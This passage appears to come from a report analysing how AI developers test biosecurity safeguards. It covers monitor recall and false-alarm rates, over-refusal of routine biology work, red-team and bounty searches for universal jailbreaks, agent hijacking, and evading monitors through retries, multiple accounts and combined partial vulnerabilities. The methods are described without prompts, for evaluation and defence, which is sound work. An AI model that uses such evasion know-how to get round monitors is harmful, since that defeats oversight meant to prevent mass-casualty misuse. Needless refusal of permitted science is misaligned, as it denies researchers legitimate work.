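| Only 45 conversations are seriously unsafe, including all 4 misses | 41 / 45 | 91.1% |

Flagging harmless conversations as unsafe has little effect on the recall figure as long as the monitor blocks them too. Overlooking unsafe conversations distorts it more, because a person and a monitor may well miss the same subtle answers. The 45 in the last row is the earlier upper estimate of how many conversations would have exceeded OpenAI's later thresholds. Recall on these serious cases would be 91.1% if all 4 misses were among them and 100% if none were.

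When the miss rate is as low as 1.3%, the result depends on a few labels. The three models that graded answers for BioTIER disagreed in about 4% of cases on a much easier question, and the same rate would affect about 12 conversations in a set of 309. Having experts re-read the 4 misses and a random sample of the unflagged conversations would take little work and remove much of this doubt.

### Why high recall can still mean mostly false alarms

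Nearly all conversations on a public service are safe, which changes what a good monitor achieves. In an invented example, a monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 10 million biology conversations, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 | 100,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,902 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

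The monitor flags about 100,000 innocent conversations to catch 99 unsafe ones, so its precision is about 0.1%. On a test set of 100 unsafe and 100 safe conversations, the same monitor would flag 99 of the first and 1 of the second, for a precision of 99%. If $b$ is the share of conversations that are unsafe (the base rate), $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

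When $b$ is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Applying the formula in reverse to the three rates in *A Biosecurity Agent* shows that about half of the paper's test cases must have been unsafe. In the hypothetical traffic above, the same guardrail would catch 60 unsafe conversations and flag some 670,000 safe ones, so its precision would fall from 90% to less than 0.01%. The 64.7% precision of ChatGPT agent's monitor was also measured on a test set full of dangerous and borderline cases, and it would presumably be far lower on ordinary traffic.

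The effect of a false alarm depends on how the flag is handled. If each of the 100,098 flags went to a human reviewer for five minutes, the review would take over 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work. A second automated check can cut this time sharply if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If the monitor blocks answers by itself, no review is needed, but it blocks one in every hundred harmless biology conversations.

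False-positive rates are much easier to measure than miss rates. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 safe conversations with no flags. A large service produces that many quickly, but confirming that they are safe is difficult.

### BioTIER, a test of both errors

BioTIER measures whether models refuse, not whether a monitor flags. If a refusal counts as a flag, its 398 dangerous prompts give a recall and its 144 benign prompts give a false-positive rate. Between April and June 2026, Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from 10 developers, with the highest publicly available reasoning settings and no tools. They counted a block by the provider's filter as a refusal.

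Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, and many of them answered most of the dangerous ones too. The models that refused the most dangerous prompts were also the ones that refused the most benign ones. A convenient way to combine the two errors is Youden's J, which Weidener and colleagues use for their own benchmark:

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}.$$

A J of 1 means no errors. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. The J values in the table are calculated from the published rates, and are shown as ranges where Marshall and colleagues give only a range for a group of models.

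| Model and date of test in 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, April | 96.4% | 23.7% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May | 95.5% | 21.3% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | 94.9% | About 11–14% | 0.81–0.84 |
| Grok 4.20, May | 80.2% | About 2–5% | 0.76–0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May | 45.5% | 2% or less | 0.44–0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | 73.5% | 4% or less | 0.70–0.74 |
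| DeepSeek-V3.1, May | 5.6% | 2% or less | 0.04–0.06 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest recall, but Opus 4.8 is only 1.5 points lower and makes roughly half as many false alarms. Weidener and colleagues found a similar reversal on their protein-design prompts, where Grok 4.20 had the highest J of any model (0.787) but ranked only seventh by how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

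The data mostly support SecureBio's view that these false alarms are judgement calls about prompts that border on risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 benign prompts on borderline themes (38%) and 10 of the 84 on other biology topics (12%). But 12% is still high for subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology, where most other models refused almost nothing. The overall rate of 23.7% therefore depends on how many borderline prompts the experts chose to write. Ordinary users ask fewer of these, so they should see a lower rate.

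A developer can make a safeguard stricter by lowering its threshold for refusal, which catches more dangerous requests but also causes more false alarms, or by making it better at distinguishing dangerous requests from benign ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have improved in the second way. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on 2 July, its refusal rate on dangerous prompts was 28 percentage points higher, with nearly all of the increase coming from a filter on the provider's side, while its score on benign prompts changed by no more than about 2 points. But most models score above 98% on the benign prompts, which are too easy to reveal many new false alarms, so the test may have missed some.

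Over the same weeks, the refusal rate on the dangerous prompts fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Grok 4.20, although the model names, prompts and grading stayed the same. Only Opus 4.8 held steady. A refusal rate therefore needs a date as well as a sampling interval, since the interval from May would not have helped predict the rates in July.

BioTIER's prompts are single questions in English, without jailbreaks, so a model could score high and still be vulnerable to many attacks.

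### How many false alarms are worth one catch

*BioSecBench-Refusal* reports much worse results on the same trade-off. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research, and its 46 red-team tasks hide a hazard in an attached file, such as a protein sequence. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazards, which would make J negative. Combinations that refused more of one also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91). Most blocks came from filters that acted before the model began to reason. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only 4%.

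The tasks were bound to be hard for filters that respond mainly to vocabulary, because the experts wrote the dangerous ones to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine ones were full of them. The paper also says that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so refusing one isn't always an error. Even so, such filters inconvenience honest biologists more than attackers, because honest biologists name what they work on and attackers have a reason to avoid doing so.

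LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the benchmark's creators, who calls his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "one of frustration". LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has an interest in fewer refusals, but the complaint is plausible. Weidener and colleagues, who also work for a company in the field, point out that a refusal at any step of an automated research pipeline stops the whole pipeline. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 50-step job would fail about 39% of the time.

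The argument for tolerating so many false alarms is that a false alarm wastes some of a scientist's time, whereas a miss could in the worst case contribute to an epidemic. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and a developer can give vetted researchers separate access. J reflects none of this because it weights both errors equally. Consider two invented monitors, one with 99% recall and a 21% false-positive rate, the other with 79% and 1%. Both have a J of 0.78. In the 10 million conversations, the stricter one catches 20 more unsafe conversations and flags 2 million more safe ones, or 100,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. LatchBio later ranked Grok 4.6 first on its benchmark by a weighted sum of the two kinds of success, and any such ranking depends on the weights.

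Taken literally, the argument that developers should accept many false alarms because a miss is far worse would justify blocking biology altogether. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should block any conversation with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, and the average chance in the invented traffic is one in 100,000. The argument is reasonable only if the estimate of how bad a miss is reflects that most people who get an unsafe answer will never harm anyone.

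Whether the attacker can get the answer elsewhere also matters. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more permissive models raised the total only to 388. For those questions, another refusal from Claude hinders an honest biologist and delays an attacker by perhaps a few minutes, unless Claude's answer would have been much better than the other models' answers, a difference BioTIER doesn't measure.

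## Attackers who adapt, and searches that find nothing

OpenAI concedes in the April 2025 card that its replay of 309 recorded conversations does not simulate attackers who try something new after being blocked. A real attacker can rephrase the question, start a new conversation or try again later. Only a live test can measure how well a safeguard stops such an attacker, but a live test that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a recall figure.

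### Trying again after a block

Repetition helps even an attacker who learns nothing. If the monitor misses a share $p$ of unsafe conversations and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one miss in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With OpenAI's miss rate of 1.3%, the chance of at least one miss is 12% after 10 attempts and passes 50% after about 53. Across the 95% interval for the miss rate, the number of attempts needed to reach 50% ranges from 21 (at a miss rate of 3.3%) to 198 (at 0.35%).

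An "attempt" here is a conversation in which the model has already given unsafe help, because it had done so in all 309 conversations. OpenAI's red-teamers needed about 3.2 hours per conversation, so 53 would have taken them about 170 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. OpenAI assumes in its threat model that an attacker will persist for weeks or months. On these assumptions, the monitor alone would probably not stop a patient attacker with the red-teamers' skills from getting at least one unsafe answer.

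The assumptions are poor, though, and their errors don't all go in the same direction. In the extreme case, a monitor always catches 98.7% of attack methods and always misses the other 1.3%. An attacker who repeats a single method 53 times then still has only a 1.3% chance of success, while one who tries 53 unrelated methods has a 50% chance. After finding a method that works, the second attacker can reuse it and get through every time.

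A skilled attacker also learns from blocked attempts. Suppose each block raises the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth, from 1.3% to 1.43% after the first block. The chance of at least one success then passes one half at attempt 20. With a constant 1.3% chance, that takes 53 attempts.

Bans help the developer. At a miss rate of 1.3%, the monitor blocks about 76 unsafe conversations for each one it lets through, and every block is an opportunity to notice the account. If a block leads to a ban with probability $b$, the chance that the attacker gets a miss before a ban is

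$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}.$$

With $b$ at 5%, this is about 21%. But an attacker who could return unrecognised under new names would reach one half with three accounts. OpenAI lists abuse through multiple accounts and the return of banned users among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. It says it has measures against people who come back, but it doesn't publish anything like $b$, so an outsider can't tell whether 53 is too high or too low.

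### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it is less concerned about one response getting past one layer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps to make a weapon. It describes this as a hypothesis. If misses happened at random, an attacker would need about 770 unsafe conversations on average to get ten misses, and nearly all of those conversations would end in a block that OpenAI could see.

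A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the attacker does the difficult work only once. This is why OpenAI made preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its safeguard work on ChatGPT agent and directs many of its testers to look for them.

Searching for a jailbreak produces a different kind of evidence from scoring a baseline set, which gives a proportion of a fixed number of cases. A search is measured by the effort spent on it, and its result is whether the testers found a jailbreak. One working universal jailbreak proves that someone can defeat the safeguards, however high their recall. If the testers find none, we know for certain only that they didn't find one in the time they had.

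OpenAI thinks some such jailbreaks likely exist for any model based on deep learning, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. If so, the useful thing to estimate is how long it takes to find one.

### How much an empty search rules out

Suppose testers succeed at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that they have no success in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that an empty search leaves plausible:

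$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

The rule of three applies to hours as well as conversations. After 40 hours without a success, the rate could still be as high as 0.075 successes per hour, or about one every 13 hours.

The last column below compares this with the time an attacker might have. It gives the chance that someone working full time for a month (160 hours) succeeds at least once, if the true rate is the highest one compatible with the search.

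| Hours searched without success | Highest plausible rate | Chance of success in 160 hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | One every 13 hours | Over 99.9% |
| 400 | One every 133 hours | 70% |
| 4,000 | One every 1,333 hours | 11% |
| 9,400 | One every 3,133 hours | 5% |

To bring the attacker's chance of success below 5%, testers would have to search for nearly 60 times as many hours as the attacker has and find nothing. Anthropic's first bounty produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours, and even that would leave the chance at about 10%. These are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower.

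The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe. It treats the first hour as being as promising as the hundredth, and one hour from each of a hundred people as equal to a hundred hours from one person. But one person with a hundred hours may find attacks that none of the hundred would. Testers may also run out of ideas after a few days, and their remaining hours then add to $T$ without adding much evidence. If they find an attack and the developer patches it, the count of hours for the new version should start again at zero.

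It is also not always clear which hours belong in $T$. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of stress-testing for the company's biological safeguards across three campaigns. The GPT-5 card gives a similar total for work that also covered violence and prompt injection. If both totals describe the same work, using 5,000 in the formula would give a limit that is much too low.

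### What outside testers found

The 40 hours in the example come from FAR.AI's test of ChatGPT agent. Over two weeks, its testers found three partial vulnerabilities, which overcame some of the layers of defence but not all of them. They found no complete bypass, so the limit of one success every 13 hours applies only to complete bypasses. The partial vulnerabilities also averaged one every 13 hours, by coincidence, but with only three of them the 95% interval runs from one every 5 hours to one every 65.

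FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resilient to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. This comparison is probably more informative than the absolute result. If the same team puts similar effort into two systems, its blind spots affect both, so the comparison can be fair even when the total hours are few. But OpenAI doesn't name the other models or give their results.

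The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked longer and with much more help. Its testing ran from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. Besides the policy text and the monitors' reasoning, OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards and configurations with some protections switched off. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again.

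In four such rounds before the launch of ChatGPT agent, UK AISI found the seven universal attacks mentioned earlier. OpenAI says that it patched all seven and that it would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing. By the end of the wider collaboration, UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

The first of these tests used o3 with an earlier set of safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say whether that set included the monitor from the April replay, but the dates make it plausible. If it did, a monitor with 98.7% recall on a baseline set was part of a system that a well-equipped team could defeat with a universal attack soon afterwards. These results would be compatible, because the replay used conversations whose writers may never have tried to get past the monitor, while UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning as it designed its attacks.

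Some of the faults would not have appeared in a replay. UK AISI found configuration problems in the product that let harmful content go in or come out without triggering moderation. In a replay, engineers give every conversation to the monitor, so they can't discover that the live product sometimes fails to pass one on.

OpenAI also reports UK AISI's view that, by the end, a universal attack on the full moderation system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI infers that a malicious user who tried this would probably be noticed and banned. That seems reasonable, but nobody observed it because bans were turned off. The inference also assumes that the attacker develops the attack on the service that raises the flags. The seven attacks found in the earlier rounds also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, so an attack doesn't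 have to be developed entirely on the product it defeats.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested prototypes of ChatGPT agent's safeguards with biological queries that OpenAI supplied, but the card gives no separate result for this work. CAISI's detailed findings concern attackers taking over the agent itself. It found two vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could reach in a session and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made these vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The episode doesn't directly concern biological answers, but it shows why a list of partial vulnerabilities should not be too reassuring,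 since an attacker may be able to combine them.

For Astra, four private organisations searched for jailbreaks with feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked their attempts. OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. It judges severity first by how much forbidden content a jailbreak unlocks and then by how much it degrades the model's performance. The testers could therefore have found lesser weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent searching, so a reader can't calculate even the rough limit of $3/T$.

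One measured portion of OpenAI's own automated jailbreak search for Astra used at least 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the computing for the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The card doesn't report a separate outcome for biology.

### Prizes for a universal jailbreak

Since July 2025 OpenAI has also offered money for universal jailbreaks of products already in use. In the first programme, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), participants had to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. The rules changed somewhat in later rounds.

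| Product | Testing | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | One prompt, ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | One prompt, five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 onwards | Ongoing private programme, announced 9 July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined challenge | $50,000 for GPT-5.6 |

The GPT-5 rules come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and the original GPT-5.5 rules from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) reports the GPT-5.5 testing dates and says the test covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI coding product. OpenAI (2026) announced the private programme and the higher reward.

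For both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. This is stricter than what a real attacker needs. A person who got all ten answers but set off one flag would not win the top prize, though an attacker might accept that result. The GPT-5 rules also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts, which is closer to the real danger.

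A bounty can attract people the company would never have thought to hire, but it does not measure $T$, although the prize allows a crude guess. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour and thinks they have a one-in-ten chance of winning $25,000 should stop after about 25 hours. A prize of $50,000 would justify about 50 hours. Both are well short of the month that a determined attacker might spend. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties also paid the top reward only to the first person to succeed, so participants who expected strong competition had less reason to start.

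Outsiders also depend on OpenAI for news of the results, because participants in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties had to sign an agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all findings. They can't infer the results from the increase to $50,000 either, since OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody had claimed it or because it wanted more experienced people to take part.

### Success against a budget of attempts

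Astra's card includes a test that comes closer to the missing measurement. OpenAI built automated attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises and let them talk to the model over several turns, so they could change strategy based on its answers. Each attacker got $n$ attempts, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all $n$.

This score is much harsher than an average. It also separates two situations that look identical when the attacker has only one attempt. In the first invented case below, the attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any of 100 harmful tasks. In the second, the attacker never succeeds on 90 of the tasks and has a 50% chance per attempt on the other 10.

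| Attempts allowed | Tasks defended: same weakness everywhere | Tasks defended: weakness in 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 90% |

In the first case, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds on nearly every task. In the second, the developer has ten tasks to fix, and more attempts hardly help the attacker with the rest. If the developer published only the single-attempt score, readers couldn't tell which case applied.

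OpenAI presents the results as a chart and reports that Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training and describes them as quite different from the ones used in training, so the improvement is fairly good evidence that what Astra learned carries over to new attackers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved, although OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

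The test is still of limited use for judging biological safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how much of it concerned biology, and it switched off the production safeguards, so the attackers faced only the model's training. The same card also reports a test with Astra's safeguards enabled, in which Gray Swan measured how often instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could publish the same kind of figure for biological jailbreaks without revealing any prompts.

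### What happens after a miss

OpenAI argues that the monitor doesn't have to stop every attack, because other measures limit what a successful attacker can do. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI accepts that someone may discover an unknown universal jailbreak after launch. It considers the remaining risk sufficiently small because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who seek dangerous content may lose their accounts, and OpenAI expects to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and patch them quickly.

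The argument has some force, because even a late ban can interrupt an attacker who needs help for weeks. For Astra, OpenAI can also take steps short of a ban, such as placing a suspicious account under extra monitoring or stricter blocking, or restricting its access to advanced biological help. Patching is more limited. OpenAI looks for jailbreaks on social media, through its bounty and in the biological queries that users send. An attacker who finds a method and keeps it secret can be discovered only through those queries, and only if OpenAI recognises them as dangerous.

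OpenAI tested its enforcement process for ChatGPT agent on two days of red-team traffic and showed that each step led to the next. Every active red-teamer's account reached the queue for high-risk accounts, where staff reviewed it by hand, and was then banned. The trial was worthwhile because a company that had never run one could easily discover during a real attack that its queue didn't work.

This result is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch a real attacker. All the traffic came from red-teamers, so the reviewers could not wrongly ban a legitimate biologist, and a policy of banning everyone would have scored perfectly. The red-teamers also had no reason to be discreet. They were trying to get as much dangerous content as possible, whereas someone who feared a ban might ask one worrying question among fifty ordinary ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reviewers knew whose accounts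 they were, how long the bans took or what the red-teamers had obtained by then.

Even if all 16 biologists from the jailbreak campaign had been active and OpenAI had caught every one, the sample would be so small that the true rate of missed attackers could still be about one in six. A more convincing trial would hide a few red-teamers among ordinary users for a month without telling the reviewers, and record how many the reviewers found, how quickly, and how many innocent users they banned.

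### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose three layers of defense each let through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that the layers share, and the layers are otherwise independent, about 1.1% get through, which is eleven times as many. Improving each layer separately would hardly help, because nearly all the failures come from the shared weakness.

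OpenAI's layers all use the same taxonomy of dangerous content, so a topic missing from it could be missing from every layer. The reasoning monitor checks only what an earlier classifier has passed on. The configuration faults that UK AISI found would have disabled more than one layer, since content that never triggers moderation presumably isn't flagged for a human reviewer. Similarly, FAR.AI noted that ChatGPT agent's safeguards rely heavily on monitoring while the model reasons and uses tools, which makes this monitoring a potential single point of failure.

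There is also evidence on the other side. The three vulnerabilities FAR.AI found were partial because at least one layer held each time. FAR.AI also saw an advantage in the monitor reading the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, since it can then take into account what the model is trying to do. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, with the stated aim of making their failures less correlated. It also kept a kind of classifier, first deployed with two of the GPT-5.6 models, that looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity, which an attacker can't disguise simply by wording the answer differently. However, these classifiers only pause the answer or pass it on for a closer check, so an answer they flag won't be blocked if that check wrongly judges it harmless.

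The best way to find out whether two layers share weaknesses is to test one on the conversations that got past the other, as OpenAI's April replay did for the model and the monitor. All 309 conversations had got past the model, and the monitor caught 305 of them, so the two did not share most of their weaknesses. OpenAI could then have given human reviewers the accounts behind the 4 misses to see how many they would have banned. Four accounts would be too few for a useful rate, but UK AISI's universal attacks could supply more, from people who were trying to defeat both the monitor and the model.

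## Whether unsafe conversations track real danger

Developers collect unsafe conversations because they assume that the answers would help someone cause harm. Red-teamers flag an answer when it seems to break a policy, but how much it would help an attacker also depends on what the attacker already knows and owns. If few of the 309 conversations would have helped anyone, the fact that the monitor caught 305 of them shows that it enforces OpenAI's policy well, but not that it prevents much harm.

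### From an unsafe answer to a harmful act

An unsafe answer adds to the danger only if all of the following are true:

- The content is correct.
- The person couldn't easily have found it elsewhere.
- The person can act on it.
- The step it helps with was a bottleneck, so that without help the person would have given up or lost a lot of time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of flagged answers are correct and half of those are hard to find elsewhere. Suppose also that a given user could act on 30% of the answers that are both, and that 30% of those concern a real bottleneck. Then about 3% of the conversations, or 10 of the 309, would meet all four conditions. The share depends on the user, because a graduate student in virology can use answers that a philosophy student can't understand.

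Models often make biology errors that a beginner can't spot. Joe Torres, who helped run a laboratory trial of AI assistance, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An attacker can ask a second model the same question, but a beginner may not know which model to believe. These errors are still an unreliable safeguard, mainly because newer models make fewer of them, so an answer that would have misled an attacker last year may now be correct.

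Early sceptics also argued that chatbots could only repeat what search engines already offered. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that getting all the information in one answer is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Most uplift studies test this by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. But a red-teamer flags an answer for its content, and OpenAI doesn't mention anyone checking whether a search would have found the same thing.

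The strongest doubts concern whether a user could act on the answer. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that part of the difficulty is getting from theory to practice. Nobody learns to diagnose and fix a failed delicate experiment from a textbook alone. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply to this kind of argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* by distinguishing basic lab skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They also claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Their argument depends heavily on this claim, which outsiders can hardly check because the details would themselves be dangerous.

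Finally, the main obstacle to making a bioweapon may be getting a laboratory rather than knowledge. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025), of the research organisation Epoch AI, cite virologists who point out that a suitable laboratory is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed, and no chatbot answer provides one. However, many people already have access to a laboratory, which shifts the concern from complete novices to people with some training, who need less help with routine steps but might still get stuck on harder ones. OpenAI's threat model separates critical steps from "semi-critical" ones, which AI would help with but not every attacker needs to complete. It would be useful to know how many of the 309 conversations concerned each kind of step.

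### Seven experts and two quizzes

OpenAI examined ChatGPT agent's potential uplift in two ways, and the results can look contradictory.

It first asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to each spend 3 to 5 hours trying potentially dangerous tasks with a helpful-only version of the agent. The experts filled out a survey on how well the agent did and how much it might help different kinds of user. On average, they rated its success on these tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. The agent's answers to questions about protocols and troubleshooting approached the level of a subject-matter expert, but it was weaker at carrying out tasks itself, partly because of technical glitches.

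The experts thought the agent could provide substantial uplift, mainly to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. It might cut days of research to minutes for them. An undergraduate would still lack practical skills, and the experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

The second study tested the product with its safeguards. OpenAI tried out the method on experienced red-teamers, then had a vendor recruit contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds but none in biology. After at least a day of practice with the agent, each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. Each quiz asked for 10 to 15 long answers about either abrin or anthrax, and graders gave partial credit for specificity and completeness.

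| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

The intervals in the last column follow from the margins of error that OpenAI published for each group.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at a Cohen's d of 0.6. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

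$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{agent}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no agent}}}{s}.$$

With a d of 0.6, the average person with the agent would score higher than about 73% of the people without it. That would be a gain of roughly 14 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. The published averages imply a d of only about 0.26 for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax.

OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6, got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, and concluded that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting. Reversing the test, to check whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, turns these into p-values of 0.05 and 0.01. The quizzes are therefore reasonable evidence against an effect as large as 0.6, although the abrin result is borderline. The failure of the original test would not normally justify OpenAI's conclusion, because a study with five participants would fail to find a large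 effect too.

These results don't rule out smaller effects. The abrin result is compatible with a gain of up to 15 points, and a study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.3 (about 7 points) more than half the time. A 7-point gain could be unimportant, or it could include the one detail a person needed.

The averages may also hide differences between people. On the abrin quiz, scores varied about twice as much among people with the agent as among those without it. The agent may have helped some participants a lot and misled others, and those it helped most are the main concern. But scores on the anthrax quiz varied about equally in both groups, so there may be another explanation.

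| | Expert assessment | Novice quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Helpful-only | Pre-release product with safeguards |
| Participants | Seven specialists | People without a background in biology |
| Outcome | Ratings, and opinions about how much others would gain | Scores on written answers |

The studies differ enough that both could be right. If the safeguards withheld the useful answers, novices with the agent should score about the same as novices without it, however capable the underlying model is. The quizzes also didn't test the people the experts expected to benefit most. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by giving some novices the helpful-only version, or by measuring what trained biologists achieved with and without it.

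### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Neither study involved laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that did, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

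Participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, so they chose their own methods and materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, so the study mainly tested how much they can help a novice rather than how well safeguards work.

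Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The result surprised many specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with strong forecasting records to predict the result before seeing it. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. This error is a reason to be cautious about the seven experts' opinions too, since they were also predicting how other people would do.

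With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The separate tasks give a somewhat different picture, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* shows.

| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
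|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5% | 7% |

To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, including a warm-up and a measurement exercise. They estimate that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models probably helped a little, but they may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

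The figures also suggest that success was concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly had completed all three tasks. Four people in one group and five in the other did this, compared with about two in each group if success at virus production had been unrelated to success at DNA assembly. The average novice may therefore be the wrong person to study, because an attack needs only one unusually capable person, and the trial included too few such people to measure how much AI helps them.

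Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, and participants couldn't study outside the sessions. An attacker might have more time and stronger motivation. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

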